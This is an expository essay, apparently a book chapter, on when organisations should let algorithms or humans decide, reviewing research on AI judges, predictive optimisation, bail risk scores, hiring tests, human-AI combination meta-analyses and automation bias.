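A human decision-maker may also affect what people tell the organisation. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, analyses a decision-maker who depends on information from someone with an interest in the result. A loan applicant, for instance, may know whether they are a good risk, but they want good terms either way and can give a false answer as easily as a true one. The lender announces a fixed rule for responding to each answer. This rule, which Iakovlev interprets as an algorithm, decides some cases. A human decides the rest by reading the answer and doing what seems best.

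If a lender lets an announced rule decide every case, applicants can answer its questions at random and the lender will still apply the rule. The lender then has no guarantee of doing better than if it had asked them nothing. A person making the decision would consider what sort of applicant gives such an answer.

In Iakovlev's simplest setup, the rule and the human each decide half the cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the loan example, the rule gives 1 to applicants who answer "good risk" and 0 to those who answer "bad risk". Answering "bad risk" loses an applicant a full point whenever the rule decides, so applicants will give that answer only if the human makes up the whole point, by giving 1 to those who answer "bad risk" and 0 to the others. The human would do that only if certain that every "bad risk" answer came from a good risk and every "good risk" answer from a bad one. So if applicants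 use both answers at all, the human can tell exactly who is a good risk by taking each answer to mean its opposite.

This makes the lender worse off, because its rule now refuses good applicants, but the loss shrinks as the rule decides a larger share of cases. If it decides 99% of them, its two responses need to differ in value to the applicant by only about 0.01.

Iakovlev concludes that full automation is never best for a decision-maker who judges each arrangement by the worst result it could lead to. This worst result excludes the possibility that all applicants give the same answer, which none of these arrangements can prevent and which a lender might well expect when applicants can give any answer without penalty. A decision-maker who could count on applicants to respond in the most helpful way would automate completely. In Iakovlev's numerical example, a health insurer's payoff is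 about 0.21 if it asks nothing, 0.23 at worst with the best mix of automated and human decisions, and 0.27 at best with full automation. The result therefore supports sending a few unpredictably chosen cases to a human, but not giving a person the final say in all of them.

### Reasons and objections

In Plato's *Laws*, the doctor who treats slaves hurries from one to the next, prescribing without listening or explaining anything. The doctor who treats free citizens learns about the illness from the patient, explains it, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas (2024) begins *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* with this passage and then asks whether AI could replace judges. He thinks the debate has concentrated on whether an AI's decisions would agree with the law and has neglected the process behind them: whether the judge can explain the decision and answer for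 it, and whether there is reciprocity between the judge and the people judged. He considers the loss of these values a drawback of AI judges, but doesn't claim that it rules them out everywhere.

The law professor Eugene Volokh considers only the result. He would in principle accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas objects that such a system might produce decisions that match the legal rules without being guided by them. This could matter a great deal to the losing side, because if the reasons in the opinion had nothing to do with the decision, refuting them would give that side no grounds to expect a different one.

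But the same may be true of people. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire that treats human decision-makers as a risky new technology, describes an experiment on a patient with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres. The right hemisphere saw a snowy scene, and the left hand, which it controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. The left hemisphere, which usually handles speech, saw only a chicken claw. When asked about the shovel, the patient immediately said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. People with intact brains also invented absurd reasons for their moral judgements after hypnotists had primed them to feel disgust at arbitrary words. By contrast, anyone can inspect a simple formula, at least if its owner publishes it.

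These experiments are good evidence that people can misreport what influenced their decisions, but their explanations are still useful because they give the person affected something to contest. If an employer says it rejected an applicant for lacking a driving licence, she can produce the licence, and a more senior manager can see that the stated ground is false without knowing the recruiter's actual reasons.

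An applicant can correct a formula's inputs. It is harder for her to argue that a feature shouldn't count in her case, because somebody has to understand the argument and have the power to act on it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that people should have the right its title describes, and that whether a rule respects it depends on how individualised and how uncertain the rule is, and how much harm it could do.

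Hearing objections can also make decisions worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved, and persuade human reviewers to raise them. The essay argues instead for reviewing how well the whole system performs. The legal scholar Aziz Huq likewise wants "better machines rather than their substitution with humans", according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, though he concedes that humans may be better at some decisions. A review of the whole system would probably prevent more errors than individual appeals, but it would do little for the applicant with the licence, who needs someone to look at her case this week.

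Many people would rather have a human decide than an algorithm, often without clear evidence about which does better, and they react more strongly to the algorithm's mistakes. This is partly because they don't know why algorithms perform well, which better information might change, and partly because they want a say in the decision, which evidence of accuracy would not give them.

### Mercy and changing the aim

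Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses an appointment, and a claimant misses hers because her son is in intensive care. An official who excuses her is applying what lawyers call equity, which means relaxing a rule where it would cause an injustice its makers didn't intend. Mercy goes further and spares someone who deserves the penalty, out of compassion. In a 2019 lecture, published in Judicature as *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law*, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales discussed the fear that an automated judge would be capable of neither equity nor mercy. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more generally that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be.

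Philosophers disagree about whether officials should show mercy at all. Tasioulas has long defended its place in court decisions, but Kant thought that pardoning offenders was, with narrow exceptions, the greatest injustice. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) see a danger in the discretion that mercy requires. An official who can excuse the claimant can also refuse to, which gives her a reason to defer to him. They argue that removing this discretion makes people freer and more equal, because nobody then depends on an official's will. A written exception for medical emergencies would protect this claimant better than a kind official would, but it can't protect a later claimant whose emergency is of a kind that nobody thought to include.

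A person can also notice that the organisation is pursuing the wrong aim. Solove and Matsumi warn that automated decisions rely too heavily on what is easy to quantify, and that this changes the nature of the decision. A manager who sees a model reject good salespeople for arriving late can ask whether the firm cares about punctuality as much as its target variable implies. But she need not overrule individual scores to act on this. If she is right, the firm should change the target variable for everyone, because if she overrules scores only for the applicants she happens to meet, the others will still be rejected.

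### Responsibility

Even the Behavioral Scientist satire grants that a human decision-maker gives people someone to hold directly accountable. Unlike a formula, an official can face questions in court about a decision or lose their job over it, and the prospect of either may make them more careful.

The argument is weaker when the person has little control over the result. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticises governments' reliance on human overseers to prevent harm from algorithms. Solove and Matsumi have doubts about automation, but they agree that people often review algorithmic output badly. A clerk with 90 seconds for each file and no way to check the score can take the blame for a decision she had little part in making.

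People would still be making the decision if the clerk were removed, because someone chose the formula, the target variable and the threshold. If a bank's directors approve a rule that blocks 140 honest payments in every 10,000, they can explain why they accepted that number, and they had far more influence over it than the analyst who clicked "confirm".

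## The case against deciding some matters by prediction at all

It can be wrong to base a decision rule on prediction even when someone is accountable for the rule. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) imagine a state that abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses teenagers by a model's estimate of their accident risk. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers, with 10% more of them licensed. But wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict accidents, so families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores. Parents can't tell when a child will be allowed to drive, and teenagers who are refused a licence never learn why. Wang and colleagues think that most real uses of such predictions are no better and that people have simply got used to them.

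They define "predictive optimisation" as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then deciding about that individual based on the prediction. A college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades fits this definition. The definition excludes written cut-offs for test scores and the British medical school's program that imitated its earlier selectors. It also excludes the bank's fraud model, because whether the cardholder made a payment is not a future outcome. Dawes's equal-weight formulas involve no machine learning, so the argument does not directly apply to them either.

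### Seven objections

The first objection is that predicting an outcome is different from knowing how to change it. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case tutoring won't keep her. The decision can also affect the outcome. For example, a court that sets high bail for a defendant who seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely.

A target variable may also be a poor substitute for what the organisation cares about. ImpactPro, a tool from the US health company Optum, helps to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' healthcare costs, although the aim was to identify their healthcare needs. People with poor access to care can be very ill and still have low healthcare costs.

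Models lose accuracy when the people they score differ from the people in their data. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its risk thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

Wang and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning. Their example is an odd one because it concerns a medical outcome. It is a tool for predicting sepsis that the software company Epic released in 2017. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study found 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random one who does not, so random guessing would give 0.5.

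Better data cannot remove every disparity between groups. Suppose a calibrated model gives each defendant either a 10% or a 60% chance of reoffending, and a court detains everyone at 60%. One group has 50 people at each score, and another has 80 at 10% and 20 at 60%. Each score means the same thing in both groups, but among people who would not have reoffended, the court detains 20 of 65 (31%) in the first group and 8 of 80 (10%) in the second. Researchers found a similar disparity in COMPAS, at the expense of Black defendants. A court could even out the rates by using a different threshold for each group, but it would then treat people with the same risk differently.

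People also need a way to contest mistakes. Errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, and defendants cannot challenge the information behind their scores. Explaining decisions and hearing appeals would use up much of the savings that developers promise.

The remaining objection is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Defendants assessed with COMPAS have to say whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal, and most can probably work out which answer will help them.

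### Who has to prove what

Each objection concerns a step that every such project involves, such as choosing the target variable or gathering the data. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the same flaws in all of them and doubt that redesign can remove them. To test this, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight important ones, including COMPAS, ImpactPro, a lending model and Facebook's predictions of suicide risk. They report evidence that all seven objections apply to each of the eight systems.

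In 34 of the 56 entries, however, the evidence is partial, meaning it comes from a closely related system or from Wang and colleagues' own analysis. For Velogica, a tool for assessing life-insurance applicants, all seven entries are partial. The researchers attribute these gaps to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. A company's secrecy is a good reason to demand evidence from it, but doesn't show that its product has the flaw.

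Wang and colleagues call for a shift in the burden of proof. Until now, civil-society groups have had to show that these systems do harm, one system at a time. They would instead presume each system illegitimate until its developer and the organisation using it had answered 27 questions about the seven objections. Wang and colleagues judge the systems against developers' own claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

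The presumption against prediction is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Wang and colleagues expect more justification from a government than from a firm, and more for imposing a burden such as detention than for offering an opportunity such as a place at graduate school. A travel agency needs little justification for predicting who will want a holiday and sending them advertisements. Even a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

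The argument is also weaker when a person treats the score as one factor among several. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, found that reviewers' decisions did not systematically depend on which of two models' scores they saw. This eases the concern that an arbitrary choice of model determines who gets in but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't answer the broader critique.

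### How predictable lives are

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested the claim about social outcomes with a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Their data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, and tested the children at home. Competitors received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9.

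They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers released these outcomes for half the families and kept the rest to score the entries. They measured accuracy by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

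Perfect predictions would have an R² of 1, and predicting the average for everyone would have an R² of 0. The best predictions from 160 teams scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is about 11% smaller than it is when predicting the average, and at 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller.

A simple regression did almost as well as the winners and better than many other teams. Its four variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than the best was to the actual outcomes, and all the teams did badly on the same few families.

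Part of the failure may be due to the small sample. Dawes wanted 15 or 20 cases for every variable, whereas these teams had about six variables for every family whose outcome they knew. Modern methods handle this better than ordinary regression, but a complicated model still needs many cases to predict better than a simple one.

Prediction was also weak in a German study with many more cases. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) used administrative records of 274,515 jobseekers, including their past jobs, benefits and training, to predict how long each would stay unemployed. The model's R² was 0.15. Unemployment in Germany and eviction in America are different enough that the comparison is loose, but it suggests that large samples alone won't make such outcomes easy to predict.

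### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Models can do better at ranking people by risk. In 2012 Wisconsin launched a system that uses more than 40 features to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the system's scores against the outcomes of about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. The system's AUC was 0.80.

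The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for white pupils. Among pupils with a true graduation rate of 80%, white pupils had scores of about 0.35 and others about 0.60. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached white pupils before others at equal risk, although the state had launched the system partly to reduce racial disparities.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. These pupils had nearly identical scores, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off could reasonably count as the label's effect. They estimated an increase of 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. An earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after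 a year and no change in the other outcomes it measured.

Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models, one on all the available information and the other only on facts about the pupil's school and district. Wisconsin labels about 11% of pupils high risk, so they compared the 11% that each model rated most at risk. Of the pupils the full model picked, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those the school-level model picked.

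They argue that this difference hardly matters. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chances of anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping 11% of a year group of about 65,000 pupils would produce roughly 360 extra graduates whichever model the state used. The argument depends heavily on that assumption. If help instead led one in eight of the recipients who would otherwise drop out to graduate, using the full model would produce about 350 extra graduates and using the school-level model about 290.

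The school-level model is cheaper to build, and it can direct money or training to whole schools, which Perdomo described to The Markup (2023) as "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of more than 500 schools account for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts. But struggling pupils at good schools may get no help. The approach also depends on the state's districts being so segregated, and Perdomo and colleagues caution against using it in places like New York City.

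A school-level score is a prediction, but Wang and colleagues' definition excludes it because it doesn't single out individuals. That exclusion seems harmless when a state uses the scores to allocate tutors. But the definition would also exclude a college's practice of rejecting applicants because of their school's record, and those applicants could fairly complain that the college had judged them by other people's results.

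### Better predictions or more help

A state with money to spare could improve its predictions or hire more counsellors. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two options with what he calls the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = gain from helping slightly more people / gain from predicting slightly better

In his simplest model, an organisation can help a share α of the population and chooses the people with the highest predicted benefit. If r is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit, a small increase in α adds r/α times as much benefit as an equal increase in r. For a programme that reaches 2% of pupils with predictions that correlate 0.2 with the benefit, this ratio is 10, so adding places is the better investment unless it costs more than ten times as much as an equal improvement in r. Predictions that explain only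 4% of the variation in benefit would then be good enough for the time being. If most people gain something from the help, helping two of them is usually better than working out which one would gain more.

Perdomo limits this result to help that benefits most of the people who might receive it, so it does not support building more jail cells. He also assumes that the organisation knows its costs and can predict uplift, meaning how much the help would improve each person's outcome, whereas a dropout warning predicts a student's risk of dropping out.

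Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues ask the same question about finding the people who are worst off. In their German data, about 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. If a jobcentre screened the 10% of jobseekers whom the model rated most at risk, it would find 28% of these long-term cases. Screening 25% would find 56%, and screening about 40% would find 75%. A perfect model would find 67% by screening only 10%.

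They find that better prediction is worth most where an agency can hardly predict at all or is already close to perfect. Most agencies are in between, where a small increase in screening usually finds more people than an equally small rise in R². The quality of the model mattered less than one might expect, because using a decision tree that fits on a single sheet of paper reduced the share of people found by only 1–8%.

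### If nobody uses the model

The German figures also bear on Wang and colleagues' argument. The model's R² is only 0.15, but screening 10% of people with it finds nearly three times as many of the long-term unemployed as screening 10% at random. That counts against a partial lottery here, which is one of the replacements Wang and colleagues suggest for scarce goods. A lottery makes more sense for research grants, if nobody can reliably tell which of the qualified proposals will succeed. The German comparison doesn't establish that the model would improve on current practice, because jobcentres don't choose people at random now and the study didn't compare the model with caseworkers. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment on working practice in child protection and describes risk models as valuable for refining the decisions of staff who often have little experience.

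Refusing to use a model doesn't make the outcome easier to foresee. If someone commits a crime on the spur of the moment, a judge couldn't have predicted it either. COMPAS predicted reoffending about as well as untrained people did. Several of the other objections also apply to human judgement. An interviewer may mistake charm for competence, has seen only the careers of people the firm hired, and, unlike a regression model, can be swayed by flattery.

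Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. They would often prefer written categories, like those the US used when Covid vaccines were scarce. Health workers were among the first in line, partly because they were at high risk and partly as a reward for their courage. People could understand the order and argue about it. Age also counted because it predicts death from Covid, so the categories contained a crude prediction. But a ranking by risk of death alone would not have rewarded health workers for their courage. One weakness of written categories is that well-organised groups can lobby to be included.

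A deeper disagreement is whether a decision can ever depend on a prediction alone. Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that some can. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which they regarded as futile if the patient dies within the year. By their estimate, giving the riskiest 10% of patients' operations to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations and postpone 38,533 operations for people who would have survived the year.

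Wang and colleagues object that about 80% of these postponements would be mistakes. As with the bank's blocked payments, whether that is too many depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Their better objection is that the model predicts who will die, but doesn't predict who would benefit most from surgery or take into account what risks patients would accept. A patient in severe pain may want the operation even if her chances are poor, and a more accurate forecast of her death wouldn't show that she is wrong to want it.

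## Do people improve on the algorithm when they can overrule it?

In one experiment, people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. They were right 55% of the time on their own, and an algorithm was right 73% of the time. People who saw the algorithm's answer before giving theirs were right 69% of the time, which was much better than people did alone but worse than if they had simply copied the algorithm.

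The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses this experiment and distinguishes two comparisons. Human augmentation means that a person with an algorithm does better than the person alone, and human–AI synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. If the law requires a person to decide, augmentation is the relevant test, because the alternative is a person deciding without help. An organisation that is free to let the algorithm decide needs synergy to justify giving a person the final say, at least if accuracy is its only reason for doing so.

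### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large difference, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The table shows how the second difference varied.

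| Experiments | People with AI against the better of the two alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

About 85% of the effect sizes come from tasks in which people choose among fixed options, as they do when approving a payment or rejecting an applicant. The gain in creative tasks is estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero.

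Whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone made more difference. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues speculate that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Organisations usually adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, and in those conditions, giving a person the final say tended to reduce accuracy. In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

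The benchmark is slightly too high, because the researchers picked the better performer from the same results they then compared with the combinations. Suppose people and an algorithm would each score 70% in the long run, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two measurements will average 71.7%, so a combination that would also score 70% in the long run will tend to look worse. With 50 people in each group and an equally noisy measurement of the AI, the benchmark is too high by at most about 0.08 standard deviations. This may explain some of the average loss, but probably not most of it.

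A more serious complaint is that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn to tell when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback. With it, human–AI combinations outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.12, and without it they fell short by 0.17, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference.

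Feedback at work is also slower and less complete than in a laboratory. A fraud analyst may hear within weeks that a payment she released was fraudulent. A recruiter waits months to see how a hire turns out, and never learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

These experiments mostly predate today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever was better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second estimate is based on only 171 effect sizes, because more than nine in ten comparisons did not include the AI alone.

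The agreement between the two meta-analyses is suggestive, but the same team produced both and checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated work. The team accepted only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the systems tested are probably older than those now on sale. It also excluded simple predictive models, so the newer figures are only indirect evidence about managers who look at risk scores.

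### Managers and job tests

Many participants in laboratory experiments have no information about a case beyond what the algorithm uses. Someone judging a hotel review, for example, reads the same text that the algorithm analyses, so they have no additional facts that could justify overruling it. A manager who has interviewed an applicant may well have information that the algorithm lacks, which makes the case for allowing overrides stronger.

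Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for one kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker who left had stayed 99 days, much of it in paid training, so the firms were keen to hire people who would stay. A testing company rated applicants green, yellow or red from an online questionnaire. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

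Locations adopted the test at different times, which allowed a comparison of hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, so managers did better with the test than without it, even though they were free to ignore it.

To see whether ignoring the algorithm helped, Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions. When a manager hires a yellow applicant, each green applicant she passes over counts as one exception. When she hires a red, each green or yellow she passes over counts as one. The exception rate is this count divided by the highest possible count for the same applicants and vacancies. For example, if six greens and four yellows apply for four jobs and she hires three greens and one yellow, she has made three exceptions, one for each green she passed over. Hiring all four yellows would have made 24, so her rate is 3/24, or 12.5%. The average rate across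 nearly 3,700 pools of applicants was 22%.

Among managers at the same location, those who overrode the algorithm more often hired people who left sooner. If managers had overridden it only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have made better hires. They do not seem to have accepted shorter tenure in exchange for higher productivity, because overrides were not associated with higher output per hour, which the researchers could measure for about a quarter of the hires.

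The firms' records don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks the same as one who rejected them. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit this problem, but they didn't run an experiment that assigned managers to override more or less often. Because they compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, their results support a cap on exceptions better than a ban. The few exceptions that a cautious manager makes may be good ones.

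### Judges and risk scores

Individual judges decide enough bail cases for researchers to assess each judge separately. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) assesses judges this way in a large mid-Atlantic city in the US. Judges there see two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation to release or detain. The law lets judges consider only these two risks, so it is reasonable to assess them on how well they predict missed court dates and new arrests.

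A judge may override the recommendation because she wants to release more people than the tool's designers did, or because she thinks the tool has ranked the defendants wrongly. To isolate the effect of ranking, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 (17.5%) commit misconduct, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would have released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, but the judge jailed some of them, so their outcomes are unknown. Researchers could estimate the missing outcomes, as in the New York bail study, from other judges who saw similar defendants and released more of them. If the misconduct rate is 13% among those released by judges who release 80% of these low-scoring defendants, and 14%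 for judges who release 90%, extending the trend to 100% gives a rate of 15% for the algorithm. The judge's overrides have therefore raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

In the real data, overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

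The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar politics and years of experience, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues also built models that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, much as lens-model researchers had done with clinicians. The other judges did worse than the model of their decisions, but the better judges outperformed theirs, which suggests they were using valuable private information.

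In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After one defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants.

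This fits the earlier finding that people's departures from their usual weights barely help on average, although a few people's departures may still help. A court can't identify those people from their CVs and needs a long record of their decisions. The estimates also depend on how the researchers extended the line to defendants whom judges had jailed. Several methods gave similar results, but without any assumptions about those defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98%.

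### When the score changes little

In a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment covering 1,891 cases, the judge saw the score in some cases and not in others. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that the score had little overall effect on decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. This comparison does not show whether the score alone would have done better. A 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, *Man and Machine*, similarly concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence on when this helps.

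Improvement is harder to define in sentencing. Judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but they were lenient to young defendants whose scores were high. The tool did not bring the expected gains in public safety. If those judges thought young people deserved less punishment, they were not misjudging risk, and we can't conclude from the number of later offences that they decided badly.

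The same difficulty affects college admissions, where a college wants a varied class and no record shows which applicants it should have admitted. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* therefore tested only whether the score changed decisions. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that differed in the years of data used to fit them. For each of 19,545 applicants, they randomly chose which model's score admissions officers would see. The models put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but applicants were admitted only 0.42 percentage points more often when officers saw the higher of their two scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

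That looks like evidence of independent judgement, but the estimate is less precise than it seems. The data are compatible with a higher score raising the admission rate by about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so a higher score might have improved an applicant's chances by a quarter. In addition, the models predicted whom the college would admit, based on its past decisions. An officer who ignored such a score may simply have preferred to read the file.

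### Why people misuse advice

People sometimes reject good advice and sometimes accept bad advice. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still does better than the available person. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which lay people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. The two findings are compatible if people trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust when they see it fail.

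If so, the job itself may produce aversion to the algorithm. Under the bank's cheapest rule, 140 of every 200 blocked payments are honest, so an analyst who phones those customers will find that the system was wrong seven times out of ten. She has good reason to feel that it raises too many false alarms, and she doesn't see the frauds that a laxer rule would have let through.

People also defer to algorithms when they shouldn't, a tendency called automation bias. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in healthcare, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. In another experiment, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

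Yet staff on a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow the risk score when the system displayed a wrong one, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They had the details of the call to compare with the score, which may be why they did better than the monitors. Similarly, doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, according to work that Angelova and colleagues cite, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

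Better AI can make people less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found in an experiment that recruiters with a better AI put in less effort. This can be a sensible use of a recruiter's time. If the AI is wrong in one case in 20, she has to check 20 files on average to find one mistake, and if it is wrong in one in 100, she has to check 100. But the organisation is paying her to find those mistakes, and its records may show only that she agreed with the AI, not whether she checked the file.

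Even professional radiologists were, on average, no more likely to make the correct decision when Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave them an algorithm's predictions. They gave the predictions the wrong weight, partly because they counted evidence twice when it informed both the prediction and their own judgement, an error called correlation neglect.

People sometimes follow or override a recommendation more to avoid blame than to be accurate. A judge who releases someone against advice is open to blame if that person commits a crime, but less so if release was recommended. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which is consistent with the recommendation making leniency less risky for the judge. But when Kentucky made a recommendation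 the default, judges overrode it in favour of harsher bail more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made these judges follow the algorithm more often without improving how they used it.

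### Finding out in one organisation

Results vary so much between settings that a bank can't rely on the average to decide whether its analysts should be able to overrule its model. It can find out from its own cases if it records the score, the recommended action, the final decision and the reason for any override for each payment. If analysts also record their own view before they see the score, the bank can tell how well they would have done without it.

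It then has to weigh the outcomes by their costs. Suppose an analyst releases 200 payments that the system had blocked, and 24 turn out to be fraudulent. At the original costs of 20 for blocking an honest payment and 180 for missing a fraud, the 24 frauds cost the bank 4,320. Leaving all 200 payments blocked would have cost 3,520, for the 176 honest payments. Her overrides therefore lost the bank 800, even though 88% of them were correct.

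Even so, 200 cases are too few to justify taking away her power to override. The long-run fraud rate among her releases could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%, and her overrides would save money if it were below 10%. If the rate stayed at 12% over 2,000 releases, the bank could be fairly confident that it was above 10%. Few organisations have that many overrides for each employee, so most will learn whether overrides help overall long before they learn which employees' overrides help.

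A bank sees what happens to payments that its fraud analyst releases, but not to those she blocks against the model's advice. It could let a small random sample of these through and absorb the losses. The bank should also compare her with the model at the same number of blocked payments, because someone who blocks twice as many will miss less fraud even without any skill at spotting it. It can test whether it needs her at all by letting the model alone decide a random share of payments.

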